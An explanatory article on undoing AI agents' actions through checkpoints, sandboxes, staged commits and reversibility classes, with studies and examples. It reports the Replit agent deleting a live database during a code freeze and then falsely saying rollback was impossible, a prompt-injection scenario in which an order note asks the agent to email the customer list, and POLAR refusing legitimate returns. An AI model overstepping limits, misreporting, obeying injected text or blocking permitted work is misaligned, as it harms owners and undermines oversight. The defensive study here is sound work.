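# Rollback for AI agents: checkpoints, sandboxes, staged commits and dry runs

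## What it means to undo an AI agent's action

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. Businesses and individuals let agents edit files, change databases, spend money and send messages, and agents sometimes make mistakes. Rollback returns a system to the state it had before a mistake. Related methods stop a mistaken action before it takes effect or offset it afterwards. Designers of databases and distributed systems developed most of these methods decades before AI agents existed, so that a crash would not leave, for example, a bank's records half changed. The methods have to do more for agents, because an agent can do damage even when every machine is working correctly.

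In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. On 18 July he wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, a period in which he had forbidden all changes. According to SaaStr, the loss was 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then wrote, falsely, that Replit could not roll back a database and that no earlier version survived. Lemkin later wrote that "the rollback did work", in a post that LatestLY reproduces. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data "manually", which probably means that he started the rollback himself. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson credited the recovery to the company's checkpoints, which are automatically saved copies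 of a project, and attributed the false answer to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce confident untruths. Lemkin and Replit agree that the data came back, but neither account establishes how complete it was.

The agent could reach live data because Replit then used a single database for both development and the published application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised within days to separate the two. The agent's false answer did harm because Lemkin believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Whoever decides on recovery needs a source of information other than the agent that made the mistake.

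Replit has since changed what its rollback covers. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a checkpoint still saves the project's files, settings, agent conversation and database contents. But a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and the option to include a database restores only the development one. To recover live data, the customer needs to restore it separately to a chosen moment. Replit's *Data recovery* lists seven days of history for the Core plan. Those seven days are a recovery window, the time during which someone can still undo an effect. The window helps only if the customer's detection lag, the time between a mistake and its discovery, is shorter.

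### The shop agent

In a more ordinary example, the owner of a small online shop runs an agent that can edit the website's files, update the customer database, issue refunds through a payment company and email customers. A manufacturer recalls a desk lamp that can overheat, and the owner asks the agent to take the lamp off the website, mark the forty orders that contained it, refund the buyers and email them. The agent confuses two model numbers and does all of this for the wrong lamp.

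A tool call is a request the agent makes to a program or service, such as "refund order 1182". An effect is any change that a tool call makes outside the model, and one call can have several. For example, a refund alters the payment company's ledger, moves money and may trigger a notice to the customer. A system's state is everything it holds at a given moment that its later behaviour depends on. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents that must change course mid-task, splits an agent's state into two parts. One is the agent's context and accumulated information, which is only data, so an operator can always cut it back to an earlier point. The other is the changes the agent has made to the world, and whether anyone can reverse those depends on the actions that produced them.

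An effect commits when it becomes permanent or visible outside the system that could have discarded it. The shop's edited web page commits when the shop publishes it, and an email commits when it leaves the mail server. Rollback returns to an earlier state by discarding or reversing changes. It usually needs a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the state that someone can restore.

Other tools work before the commit. A sandbox is an isolated environment whose changes do not reach the real system unless someone applies them there. For the shop, it might be a private copy of the website. A dry run reports what an action would do without doing it. Here it would list the forty orders, and the owner might notice the wrong model number. Staging holds an effect where someone can still cancel it. For example, the forty emails might wait in an outbox until the owner approves them or an hour has passed.

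Once the emails and refunds have gone out, the shop can only compensate, which means taking a new action that offsets the old one. It can apologize and ask forty people to return refunds they did not expect. Some will refuse, and some will trust the shop less. Engineers call the effects that remain after rollback or compensation the residue.

### Database transactions and where they stop

The database, one of the shop's four tools, has long had a good solution in the transaction, a group of changes that all take effect or none do. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) took the idea from contract law, where a deal binds all the parties or nobody, and listed three properties. A transaction is atomic (all or nothing), consistent (it obeys the rules laid down for the data) and durable (once committed, it survives failures).

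One common way to build this is with a log. Before the database changes anything permanently, it writes a record with the name of the transaction, the object, the old value and the new value. To abort the transaction, the database uses these records to restore the old values. To commit, it writes a commit record. If the power fails while the shop's agent is marking the twenty-third of forty orders, the database finds no commit record when it restarts, so it restores the orders' old values.

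This protects the shop from unfinished work, but not from finished work that is wrong. Marking forty orders for the wrong lamp breaks no database rule, so the transaction commits and durability preserves the mistake. Gray wrote that only a further transaction can alter the effects after a commit, and he called such a correction a compensating transaction. In his example, an employer who has underpaid a worker runs a second payment for the difference.

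The larger difficulty is that the task spans several systems. The database's log doesn't record the old contents of a file on the web server, and the payment company keeps its own records. Gray saw this problem in the example of a human travel agent who books flights, cars and hotel rooms for a customer who then cancels. Each booking is a complete transaction with another organisation, and the travel agent cannot abort it alone after it has finished. Gray wrote that the transaction concept, as he had described it up to that point, "crumbles" under this example.

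Two-phase commit is a partial answer. A coordinator asks every participating system whether it is ready to commit, and a system that agrees can no longer back out on its own. If all agree, the coordinator tells them to commit; otherwise they all abort. But the payment company would have to leave its ledger open while it waited for a small shop's decision, and the recipients of an email take no part in the procedure. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), whose *Atomix* system adds transactions to agents' tool calls, consider all-or-nothing release across such different services impossible for any software that sits above the tools.

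The length of an agent's task is a further obstacle. Transactions in 1981 lasted a second or two, and databases protected them with locks, which stop other transactions from using the same records. An agent may work on a task for an hour. If it locked forty customer records throughout, the shop could not serve those customers.

Researchers have nevertheless tried to apply the concept to the whole task. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines an agentic transaction as a finite sequence of steps, τ = ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩, where each step rᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ) consists of the model's context, its action and the environment's feedback. The sequence commits only if it meets the task's conditions and keeps every rule that must hold throughout. Otherwise the system rolls back its intermediate effects or compensates for them, so that no invalid side effects remain. The definition is useful because it requires the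 task to succeed before the sequence can commit, which a database does not check. However, leaving no invalid side effects is a goal, and compensation often falls short of it, as it does when the forty customers have already read their emails.

### The output commit problem

Distributed systems, in which processes on different machines exchange messages, have the same boundary. Each process saves checkpoints during normal operation and restarts from its last one after a crash. If a process returns to a point before it sent a message, the receiver must also return to a point before the message arrived. Otherwise, the receiver would hold a message that, according to the sender's records, was never sent. Rolling back the receiver is possible when it is also part of the system.

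Rollback stops being possible once an action's effects leave the system. A printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has handed to a customer. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues model everything outside the system as a single process that receives messages but cannot roll back or take part in recovery. Before the system sends a message to that process, it must make sure that it can recover the state from which it sends, whatever fails later. This is called the output commit problem. Gray had earlier made a similar point with the myth of Theseus, who could retrace his steps out of the Labyrinth by following the string he had unwound on the way in, but could not bring back the Minotaur he had killed.

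The classical remedy is to save enough information before each output that no crash can force the system back to a point before it. This solves only part of the problem for agents. Elnozahy and colleagues survey only failures in which a process simply stops. After such a failure, the output was correct and the system only has to remain consistent with it. When an agent has refunded the wrong customers, the output itself is the mistake, and the owner wants to undo it, which no amount of saved state can do.

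Restoring the agent can add to the damage. If the owner returns the shop agent to a checkpoint from before the refunds, its context no longer contains any trace of them, and it may issue them again. Payment services guard against this by giving each request a unique reference and treating a second request with the same reference as a duplicate. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows why this guard can fail. A conventional program repeats its request exactly, but a language model writes the request afresh and may generate a new reference, which the bank accepts as a new payment. Zheng and colleagues ran a coding agent against a simulated bank and restored it to a checkpoint after a completed transfer. All ten trials ended in a second transfer, compared with none in ten runs without a restore. The experiment was small and used one model and imitation services, so it doesn't predict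 how often this would happen in real shops. The problem seems common, though, since they also found reports of repeated calls or stale outside effects for all twelve agent frameworks they surveyed.

### Four choices for any effect

When an agent asks for an effect, the shop has four choices. It can keep the effect out of the real world for now, either by making the change in a copy that can be discarded or by holding the change back. It can also let the effect through immediately. If the effect later turns out to be wrong, the shop can compensate for it with a new action, or accept that it is final if no action can offset it.

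Having the agent edit a copy of the website is the most comfortable choice where it is available, because the owner can throw the copy away. With a checkpoint, the shop instead saves the old version and can discard the live one. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), which sorts agents' tool calls into five classes of reversibility, names three conditions that exact restoration must meet. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full; whoever is acting must be able to write it back without another person's help; and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A web page published with a wrong price fails the last condition as soon as a customer sees it, even if nobody orders.

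Holding an effect back is useful when trying it on a copy would not do the job. An email sent to a test address doesn't inform the customer, so the shop has to either send the real one or delay it. Gray used the term "real actions" for actions that nobody can undo, and his rule was to list them and wait until the transaction commits to carry them out. This causes delay, and sometimes the task cannot continue until the action happens. If an email to a customer must quote the payment company's refund number, the shop has to issue the refund before the agent can finish the email. Holding an effect back also helps only if a person or program checks it before release.

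Compensation lets the work continue, but it depends on other people. Gray proposed recording, at each step with an outside organisation, the name and details of the action that would reverse it. As a last resort, that action might be a message asking a human for help. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, explains that outside effects often can't be literally undone because the agent does not own them. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any rollback mechanism.

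The remaining effects cannot be undone, so the owner can only rely on the agent to be right or check the action beforehand. Checking matters most for these effects because a mistake can't be corrected later.

Most tasks need a mixture of methods. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Their system makes the reservations immediately because it can cancel them later, though sometimes for a fee. It holds the email and notifies the agent that the message is queued. If the flight falls through, the system cancels the bookings in reverse order and discards the email. The shop could similarly edit its website in a copy, take a checkpoint before marking the orders, and hold the refunds and emails until the owner has looked at the list. The right method depends on the setup around a tool as much as on the tool itself. For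 example, deleting a customer record is easy to undo if the shop has a recent checkpoint, but may be permanent otherwise.

An owner who has made these arrangements may be tempted to use a cheaper or less careful agent, or to give the present one more freedom. Whether that is safe depends on how serious the lasting mistakes are, as well as how many there are. If the shop can easily undo nine mistakes in ten, an agent that errs ten times as often leaves no more lasting mistakes than the present one would if nothing could be undone, but the tenth mistake may be much worse than the other nine. In the recall, the shop can correct its database, restore its website and apologise to forty puzzled customers, but the people who own the lamp that overheats still have not been warned.

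## Sorting an agent's actions by how they can be undone

Before deciding which calls to hold back and which to let through, the shop's owner needs an inventory of the agent's tools. For each tool, the inventory should list every effect of a successful call, who can undo that effect, for how long, and at what cost. The effects take the most work to find because a tool's description usually covers only the main one. Updating an order changes a database record, but the shop's software may also email the customer, send the warehouse a packing request, or pass a new address to a delivery company. Restoring the record would not recall the email or the box, so someone has to check each system's settings for other actions that an update triggers.

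The inventory should name who can undo an effect because it may not be the agent. For example, the shop's hosting company might keep nightly copies of the database that only its staff can restore. If the agent deletes a record, the owner has to ask the company to recover it. If the company keeps each copy for seven days, the recovery window is seven days. Restoring a copy may involve a fee, takes staff time, and erases any changes customers and employees have made since the copy was made.

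### Five classes of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi attach to each of their five classes a suggestion of how freely an agent may act.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The agent writes back a saved earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then tell the owner |
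| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches a result the owner accepts, at a limited and predictable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed beforehand |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unpredictable amount of work | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or adequate compensation exists | Never act without explicit authorization |

R1 is demanding because it requires all three conditions for exact restoration. For example, an audit log might record the old value of every field but give the agent no way to write it back. R3 also covers changes to passwords, access rights and service availability, even where someone could reverse them.

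When a call has several effects, the worst one determines its class. An unclassified tool counts as R4. A rule can give a lower class to a particular use of a tool, but only if it describes that use narrowly. For instance, a database command that begins with SELECT normally just reads data, but it can call a function that writes, so the first word isn't enough to justify R0.

The classes describe how fully an action can be undone, not how much harm it can do. An agent could remove the lamp's safety notice from the website for a day and then restore it exactly, but a buyer might plug in the lamp while the notice was missing.

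Notifications are a weak point in the scheme. Waghmare and Sufi give R4 to any call meant to deliver content to outsiders, even if the sender can delete the stored message. But when a notification is only a side effect of a change, they classify the call by how recoverable the change is. An order update that triggers an automatic email could therefore stay in R1. For the shop, a stricter reading seems better, because the customer receives the email whether or not sending it was the purpose of the call.

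The table below applies the classes to the shop, with that stricter reading.

| Call | Effects | Who can undo it, for how long and at what cost | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | None | Not needed | R0 |
| Edit a page in a private copy of the website | Changes a file that no customer sees | The agent, free, while the shop keeps the old version | R1 |
| Publish a page | Customers read it and may order at its prices | The agent can replace the page, but nobody can make customers forget it | R4 |
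| Change a customer record, with the old value saved and no automatic notices | Changes one record | The agent, free, while the shop keeps the old value | R1 |
| Delete a customer record, with nightly copies at the hosting company | Removes the record | The company's staff, for seven days, with the loss of changes made since the last copy | R3 |
| Delete a customer record, with no copy | Removes the record | Nobody | R4 |
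| Issue a refund | Moves money and notifies the customer | The customer can pay the money back, if willing, but nobody can recall the notice | R4 |
| Save an email as a draft for the owner | Stores a draft | The agent, free, until the owner sends it | R1 |
| Send an email | Puts a message in the customer's mailbox | Nobody | R4 |

None of these calls is in R2. A refund is the standard way to compensate for a mistaken charge, but the shop has no equally dependable way to compensate for a mistaken refund. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, publishing a page stays in R4 even if the only change is a corrected typo, because it still shows something to outsiders. The owner can authorize the publication but can't move it to a lower class.

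### The same tool in different deployments

The two rows for deleting a customer record involve the same tool and request and differ only in the backup. The owner can improve the class further by having the shop's software save each record just before the agent deletes it. Waghmare and Sufi then allow a move to R1 if the owner states what the software saves, how to restore it and how long the copy lasts. The software must confirm the copy before the call goes ahead; otherwise, the call keeps its original class. Restoring the record does not undo the call's other effects, such as a payment or an automatic message.

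Even a tool as simple as "close tab" has no single correct class, because whether the user's text can be recovered depends on the page and the browser setup. Waghmare and Sufi entered short drafts into test pages, closed the tab and reopened it with the browser's own restore command. Text in a plain, unsaved text box came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in an unsaved rich-text editor came back in none of the three. When the page had been saving every change to the browser's local storage, the text in the plain box came back complete in all three. They tried only two drafts in each condition, and the browsers' settings also differed, so the results don't rank the browsers.

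The same applies to a command that runs a program. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, uses a separate AI model to review some of the agent's actions. Whether a command such as "python script.py" is safe depends on what the file contains, so the reviewing model can open the file before it decides.

### Hints from the makers of tools

Owners cannot always rely on tool makers to have done this sorting. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a shared standard through which programs called servers offer tools to agents, describes four yes-or-no hints that a server can attach to a tool. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has no further effect, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a server omits them, the software that connects the agent to it should assume the worst on all four. Many servers do omit them,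 and some connecting software does not apply these cautious defaults strictly.

A server can also mark a tool as read-only and have it delete files anyway. Under the standard, software should therefore not rely on hints from untrusted servers. The Model Context Protocol maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxes wherever a user needs a guarantee.

Even accurate hints leave out much of what the owner needs to know. Deleting a file counts as destructive whether or not a backup exists. Sending an email isn't destructive in the protocol's sense, because it only adds something, but nobody can take the email back.

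Waghmare and Sufi measured how much this matters by converting the hints into their own classes. Read-only tools became R0, and other tools that deal with the outside world became R4. Of the rest, non-destructive tools became R1 and destructive ones became R3. No combination of hints leads to R2, because none of the hints concerns compensation.

They then compared the results with their own registry of tool classifications. The two agreed on 363 of the 481 tools they could compare. For 61 of the other 118, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask permission. The agent would need permission for 20 of these only under the registry, and for 41 only under the hints. Ten of the 20 were R0 by their hints and R4 in the registry. The comparison doesn't show which source is right, since the registry may also be wrong.

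### How far to trust the registry

The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers. It rates 333 of them R0 (they change nothing) and 115 R4 (irreversible), so more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are rated irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi drafted and audited the registry with AI help, and every entry is still marked as a draft.

The only human check of the registry's ratings was weak. Sufi, a coauthor of the scheme, reviewed 150 tools and rated 148. His rating matched the registry's for 75 tools, was higher for 67 and lower for six. For 139 of the tools, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches, so his review wasn't an independent second opinion. The match rate of about half also can't be used to estimate the registry's accuracy, because the sample deliberately included every tool from the small R1 and R2 classes.

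The results for R1 are more worrying than the overall rate. Of the registry's 31 R1 tools, Sufi kept one in that class and moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Many of the review's disagreements came from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change and who could carry out the recovery. An R1 label lets the agent act first and report later, so a wrong label removes the check that would have caught the mistake. The shop's owner should therefore accept R1 only after successfully restoring something in the shop's own systems.

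### Calls that become risky in combination

Classifying calls one at a time can also miss dangers that arise from a series of calls. Suppose a stranger places an order with the shop and writes in the delivery note that the agent should email him the customer list. Language models can't reliably distinguish their user's instructions from instructions hidden in material they read, and attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison, whom the Model Context Protocol maintainers cite, identified three abilities that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The shop's agent has all three. Looking up customers is R0, but a later email could then include their data.

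Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a session guard for this situation. Once the agent has read any data in a session, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless the owner has approved all of the call's destinations.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the guard on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in what an agent reads, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Without running the agent again, they worked out which recorded calls each policy would have stopped at to ask a person. Attackers had planted instructions in 949 runs and reached their goal in 47 of them. Waghmare and Sufi could link the success to a particular action in 29 of those 47.

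The session guard would have paused for approval before all 29 actions, while a simple rule that pauses before anything other than a read would have done so before 18. The 11 extra cases all depend on treating a request for a web page as a way to send data out, since a web address can contain private information. When Waghmare and Sufi counted these requests as ordinary reads, the guard's figure fell to 18. The gain therefore came from stricter handling of web requests, and would probably be available without the five classes.

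The guard didn't reduce the number of approval requests either. Over the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have made 1,904 requests, compared with 1,895 for the simple rule, or about 1.6 per run under either policy. Only 119 of the 770 runs in which the agent had completed a harmless task would have finished without a request. The replay also can't show whether people would have refused the harmful requests.

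### Sorting by timing and by inverse actions

Reversibility classes help the owner decide when the agent should ask, but they don't specify how to handle the call itself. In Atomix, Mohammadi and colleagues also sort effects by when they leave the system. In their travel example, the bookings are reversible, so they happen immediately, while the confirmation email is "irreversible-gated" and waits for the commit. Money transfers are in the same class as the email. The system holds bufferable effects, such as local file writes, and can discard them. An optional class covers payment services that recognise repeated requests.

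The developer who connects a tool to Atomix chooses the tool's class, and the protection depends on that choice. If a developer labelled the shop's refunds as reversible, the system would pay all forty customers immediately and have to ask for the money back if the task failed.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, have software look for a way back each time an agent proposes a change. A person first describes how each tool's effects relate to those of the others. The software then looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed call, checks it against the current state of the system, and scores each step u of the sequence π:

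- If another tool exactly reverses the effect, the step scores w, the author's confidence in that description, between 0 and 1.
- If the effect is reversible only under a condition, such as a time limit, the step scores w while the condition holds and 0 otherwise.
- If another tool only compensates, the step scores w(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the share lost, for example to a fee.
- If the call uses up something irreplaceable or reaches an outsider, it scores 0.

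The sequence gets the lowest score of any of its steps, φ(π) = min φ(u), and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the author is 0.95 confident that a cancellation compensates for a booking. With a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the booking goes ahead, but with a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and POLAR blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on τ²-bench's simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. POLAR raised the average task score, which ranges from 0 to 1, in eight of the eighteen combinations of model and task type. Four of the weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks. Most models did worse on the retail tasks, where the score of gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked that model's attempts to process returns 150 times, although a customer may be entitled to return a product.

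It's also unclear whether searching for an inverse helped. In a separate test on the airline tasks, a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses refused nearly every change, because the airline's tools have none. Its gain of 0.087 was about the same as the full version's 0.080. Kang and colleagues never ran the inverse sequences to check that they worked, and task scores don't measure how much harm the blocking prevented. A shop has more reason to follow the retail results, which suggest that the agent should ask the owner about a call it can't undo instead of refusing it.

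### How rare irreversible calls are

Few of the tool calls agents make seem to be irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that 0.8 percent of tool calls on the company's public API appeared irreversible. Anthropic had Claude classify a random sample of 998,481 calls, judging each from the surrounding context.

The method has several limits. Claude judged each call separately, because Anthropic can't reliably join calls on this service into whole tasks. It could not see a customer's backups or reviews unless the context mentioned them, and it did not distinguish real actions from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many edits to files and can often restore the old versions. The estimate is much lower than the 21 percent of tools that Waghmare and Sufi's registry puts in R4, but it measures the share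 of calls agents made rather than the share of tools available, and agents may rarely use the irreversible tools.

Even if only 0.8 percent of an agent's calls are irreversible, a long task is likely to include at least one. If every call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, the probability of at least one in a task of n calls would be 1 − 0.992ⁿ, or about 33 percent for 50 calls and 80 percent for 200. A task of 200 calls would contain 1.6 irreversible calls on average. If one in a hundred of those were wrong, a business that ran a thousand such tasks would make about sixteen permanent mistakes.

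In practice the calls are not independent, because irreversible calls cluster in certain tasks. Many programming tasks probably contain none, while one that involves writing to customers may contain dozens. For the same overall share of irreversible calls, clustering means that fewer tasks are affected but more can go wrong in each. The lamp recall is an extreme case. Apart from calls that only read, the agent publishes one page, updates forty records without triggering automatic notices, issues forty refunds and sends forty emails. The page, refunds and emails are R4, so 81 of the 121 calls, about two thirds, are irreversible. But they all depend on the same choice of lamp, so the owner could prevent the whole batch of mistakes by checking one model number before the agent publishes, pays or sends anything.

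## Sandboxes and working copies: keeping changes off the real system

The shop's agent can do useful work in a private copy of the website only if the copy behaves like the real site. To be safe, the copy also has to keep the agent's changes off the real site until the owner accepts them.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2005), in *One-way Isolation*, described an environment where programs can read the host computer's files but anything they write stays inside the environment. They credit Liu, Jajodia and McCollum with first developing the idea in 1999, to contain programs that an attacker might have taken over. Virtual machines usually block both reading from and writing to the host, so someone has to rebuild the real environment inside them and copy the results out afterwards.

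Sun and colleagues redirect each write to private storage, along with every later read of the same file. Forbidding writes would be simpler, but most programs would then fail because they need to read back what they have saved.

### How a copy-on-write workspace works

The usual technique is copy-on-write, in which the system copies a file only when a program first changes it. Brown's *Overlay Filesystem* describes a version included in Linux that uses two layers. The lower layer holds the original files and stays unchanged, while the upper layer starts empty and collects the changes. The agent sees the two combined. When it opens a file, it gets the upper layer's version if there is one and the original otherwise.

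Suppose the agent is removing the recalled lamp from the website. It opens catalogue.html and gets the original, because the upper layer is still empty. When it saves the page without the lamp, the system copies the whole file into the upper layer, then writes the change to that copy. The agent now reads the copy, while the shop's customers still see the original.

Next the agent deletes lamp.html, the lamp's own page. The system can't remove the file from the lower layer, so it puts a marker called a whiteout in the upper layer. When the agent looks for the page again, the system finds the marker and reports that the file doesn't exist. Without the marker, the system would go on to search the lower layer and find the deleted page there.

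| File | Lower layer (original) | Upper layer | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| catalogue.html | Page with the lamp | Page without the lamp | Page without the lamp |
| lamp.html | Lamp's page | Whiteout | No file |
| contact.html | Contact page | Nothing | Original contact page |

The owner can discard the work by deleting the upper layer. The original needs no repair because the agent never changed it. If the owner keeps the work, software deletes lamp.html from the original site and copies the new catalogue page over the old one.

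The ordinary Linux overlay has no command for this merge. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) adds one in BranchFS, a file system built for agents. Creating a working copy took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether the original folder held 100 files or 10,000, because the new layer starts empty. Merging took 0.3 milliseconds for one kilobyte of changes and 2.1 milliseconds for one megabyte. BranchFS read files at 1,655 megabytes per second, compared with 8,800 for reading them directly, though a faster mode reached 7,236. These measurements come from a single machine, but the delays from creating and merging copies are very short compared with the 0.1 to 10 seconds that an agent typically waits for its language model.

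BranchFS also has a safety gap. If the workspace contains a link to an absolute path outside it, an edit made through that link could change the real file.

### Choosing what to copy

Besides changing files, an agent may install packages, start programs and alter a database. Different kinds of working copy vary in how much of this they cover.

Programmers often use Git, a program that records versions of a project's files. A Git branch is a separate line of versions, and a worktree is an extra folder for working on a branch. A container gives a group of programs its own view of the files and the network, but shares the core of the host's operating system. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own operating system. Some database services can also create a branch, a copy of the database that can be changed separately.

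*Toward Systems Foundations for Agentic Exploration* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) timed how long several of these take to save and restore. Docker, a common container program, took 0.4 seconds when nothing had changed and 6.9 seconds with two gigabytes of changed files. A virtual machine on Amazon's cloud took 353 seconds even with no changes.

| Working copy | What it captures | What it misses | Cost |
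|---|---|---|---|
| Git branch or worktree | Files that Git tracks | Untracked files, many installed packages, databases, running programs | Very little time, and disk space for a second set of files in a worktree |
| Overlay filesystem | All ordinary file changes in the covered folder | Running programs, databases stored elsewhere | 0.3 milliseconds to create in BranchFS, plus a full copy of each changed file |
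| Container saved as a Docker image | The container's files, including installed packages | The memory of running programs, outside services | 0.4 to 6.9 seconds to save and restore in Xu and colleagues' tests |
| Virtual machine | A whole computer's disk, and its memory if the snapshot includes it | Outside services | 353 seconds to save and restore on Amazon's cloud |
| Database branch | The contents of one database | Files, programs, other databases | Seconds to create in Neon, a database service |

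These timings are only a rough guide, because the two groups used different machines and measured different operations. Wang and Zheng timed creating an empty layer, while Xu and colleagues timed a full save and restore. Saving a running program's memory requires other tools and belongs in the discussion of checkpoints.

A working copy also doesn't necessarily confine the agent. A Git worktree is just a folder, so an agent that can run commands can still write to any other folder its user account can change. Containers and virtual machines do confine the agent, and virtual machines usually isolate it better because they don't share the host's operating system. According to *TClone* (2026), a paper on copying agents' desktop environments, lightweight virtual machines isolate programs better than ordinary containers and use fewer resources than traditional virtual machines.

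The shop could put an overlay of its website and a branch of its customer database inside a container. The copied website's settings must then point to the database branch. If they still contain the address of the live database, the agent will change real customer records while it edits the copied pages. Lemkin's agent at Replit reached live data in much the same way.

### Running several attempts in parallel

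Because working copies take so little time and storage to create, an agent can try several solutions at once. Wang and Zheng call this pattern fork, explore, commit. Suppose the shop's checkout page has become slow and the agent has three ideas for speeding it up. The system freezes the original website and creates three copies, each with its own upper layer. The agent tries one idea in each copy and runs the same test on all three, such as timing an imaginary order. The first copy to pass merges into the original. BranchFS then marks the other two as out of date and blocks them from merging, because they started from a version of the site that no longer exists.

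An attempt can create its own copies, each of which merges only into the copy it came from. The agent can also wait for every attempt to finish and keep the one with the highest score, rather than the first to pass. This is often better for the shop, because the first attempt to pass a speed test may be the one that removed the address check. Either way, the result depends on how good the test is.

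Xu and colleagues found some evidence that exploration helps. When they disabled it, accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, fell from 30.6 to 3.4 percent. In another comparison, the success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was 20 percentage points higher when it searched from intermediate states than when it made two attempts from the beginning. That comparison used a selected subset of tasks, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere, and newer models may need less help.

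Running attempts in parallel multiplies the language model bill. BranchFS by itself discards only a losing attempt's files, so the attempt's programs can keep running. Wang and Zheng propose an addition to Linux that would stop all of them, but they have not built it. BranchFS also can't combine the best parts of two attempts.

### Merging the copy back

Before merging the changes, someone has to decide whether they are good. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cordon* that a sandbox protects the host but doesn't determine which results should reach the real system.

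A list of changed and deleted files is a good place to start. Sun and colleagues tested this by hiding an attack in a photo-album program. The program changed a file that controls who can log in to the computer, which was easy to spot in the list because a photo album doesn't need to change that file. For the lamp, the owner should expect one edited page and one deleted page, and ask about anything else.

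The list would not show that the agent had removed the wrong lamp, since the same number of files would have changed. The owner has to open the pages and compare the model number with the recall notice. Changed scripts and settings deserve particular attention because they will run on the real site, with its passwords, after the merge. Sun and colleagues recommend running the viewing tools outside the isolated environment, with read-only access to its files, so that a malicious program inside can't tamper with what the reviewer sees.

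The original may also have changed while the agent was working. BranchFS prevents this by making the original read-only, which is acceptable for a few minutes of work on web pages but not for a customer database that is taking orders. Sun and colleagues let the original change and check for conflicts at the end. Under their rule, an automatic merge must have the same result as doing all the isolated work in one step at the moment of the merge. If r(f) is the time at which the isolated work first read file f, and m(f) is the time of the last change to f in the original, the merge can go ahead when

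m(f) < r(f) for every file f that the work read.

Suppose the agent reads the price list at 10:00 and uses it to write a new catalogue page. The owner raises a price at 10:20 and tries to merge the agent's work at 11:00. The price list fails the test because the owner changed it after the agent first read it, and the new page may show the old price. An ordinary Git merge would report no conflict, since the agent and the owner edited different files.

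Databases often use a looser rule, which only requires the result to be the same as if the two sets of changes had been applied one after the other, in either order. Sun and colleagues rejected it because of cases where the agent edits a file while the owner deletes the original. The rule would allow the merge to apply the agent's edit first and the deletion second, which would remove the file the owner had just inspected and approved.

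When the check finds a conflict, the owner can abandon the work, repeat it on a fresh copy, or resolve the conflict by hand. Repeating works well for a conventional program, which will probably do the same thing again. A language model may make different edits the second time, so the owner has to inspect the new result too. Some conflicts are harmless. When Sun and colleagues tested an upgraded web server while the old one kept running, both servers wrote to the same log files. The researchers discarded the test server's log entries and merged everything else.

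The check is also valid only for the moment it runs. If the owner approves the work at 11:00 and merges it at 15:00, the software needs to repeat the check just before the merge. Sun and colleagues also lock the affected files until the merge is finished.

A database branch needs a different kind of merge. If the shop replaced its live database with the agent's branch, it would lose every order customers had placed since the branch began. Instead, it can save the agent's changes as a short list of updates, test them on the branch, check that the forty orders in the live database haven't changed since the branch began, and then run the updates there.

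### What can leave the copy

Discarding a working copy undoes everything an agent did only if its actions had no effects outside the copy. Wang and Zheng acknowledge that BranchFS doesn't reverse network messages or other outside effects when it discards an attempt. Xu and colleagues consider the mechanisms they measured sufficient only for isolated test environments, because real agents use databases, browsers and online services that keep their own state.

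Leaving live credentials in a working copy is the easiest way to let an agent affect the real system by accident. For example, a shop's website needs a secret key to issue refunds through its payment company. If the copy includes that key, an agent working there can refund real customers, and deleting the copy won't bring the money back. Similarly, if three parallel attempts each email the same forty buyers, the shop sends 120 emails and can't unsend any of them. The copy should therefore contain test credentials that can't move money or reach customers.

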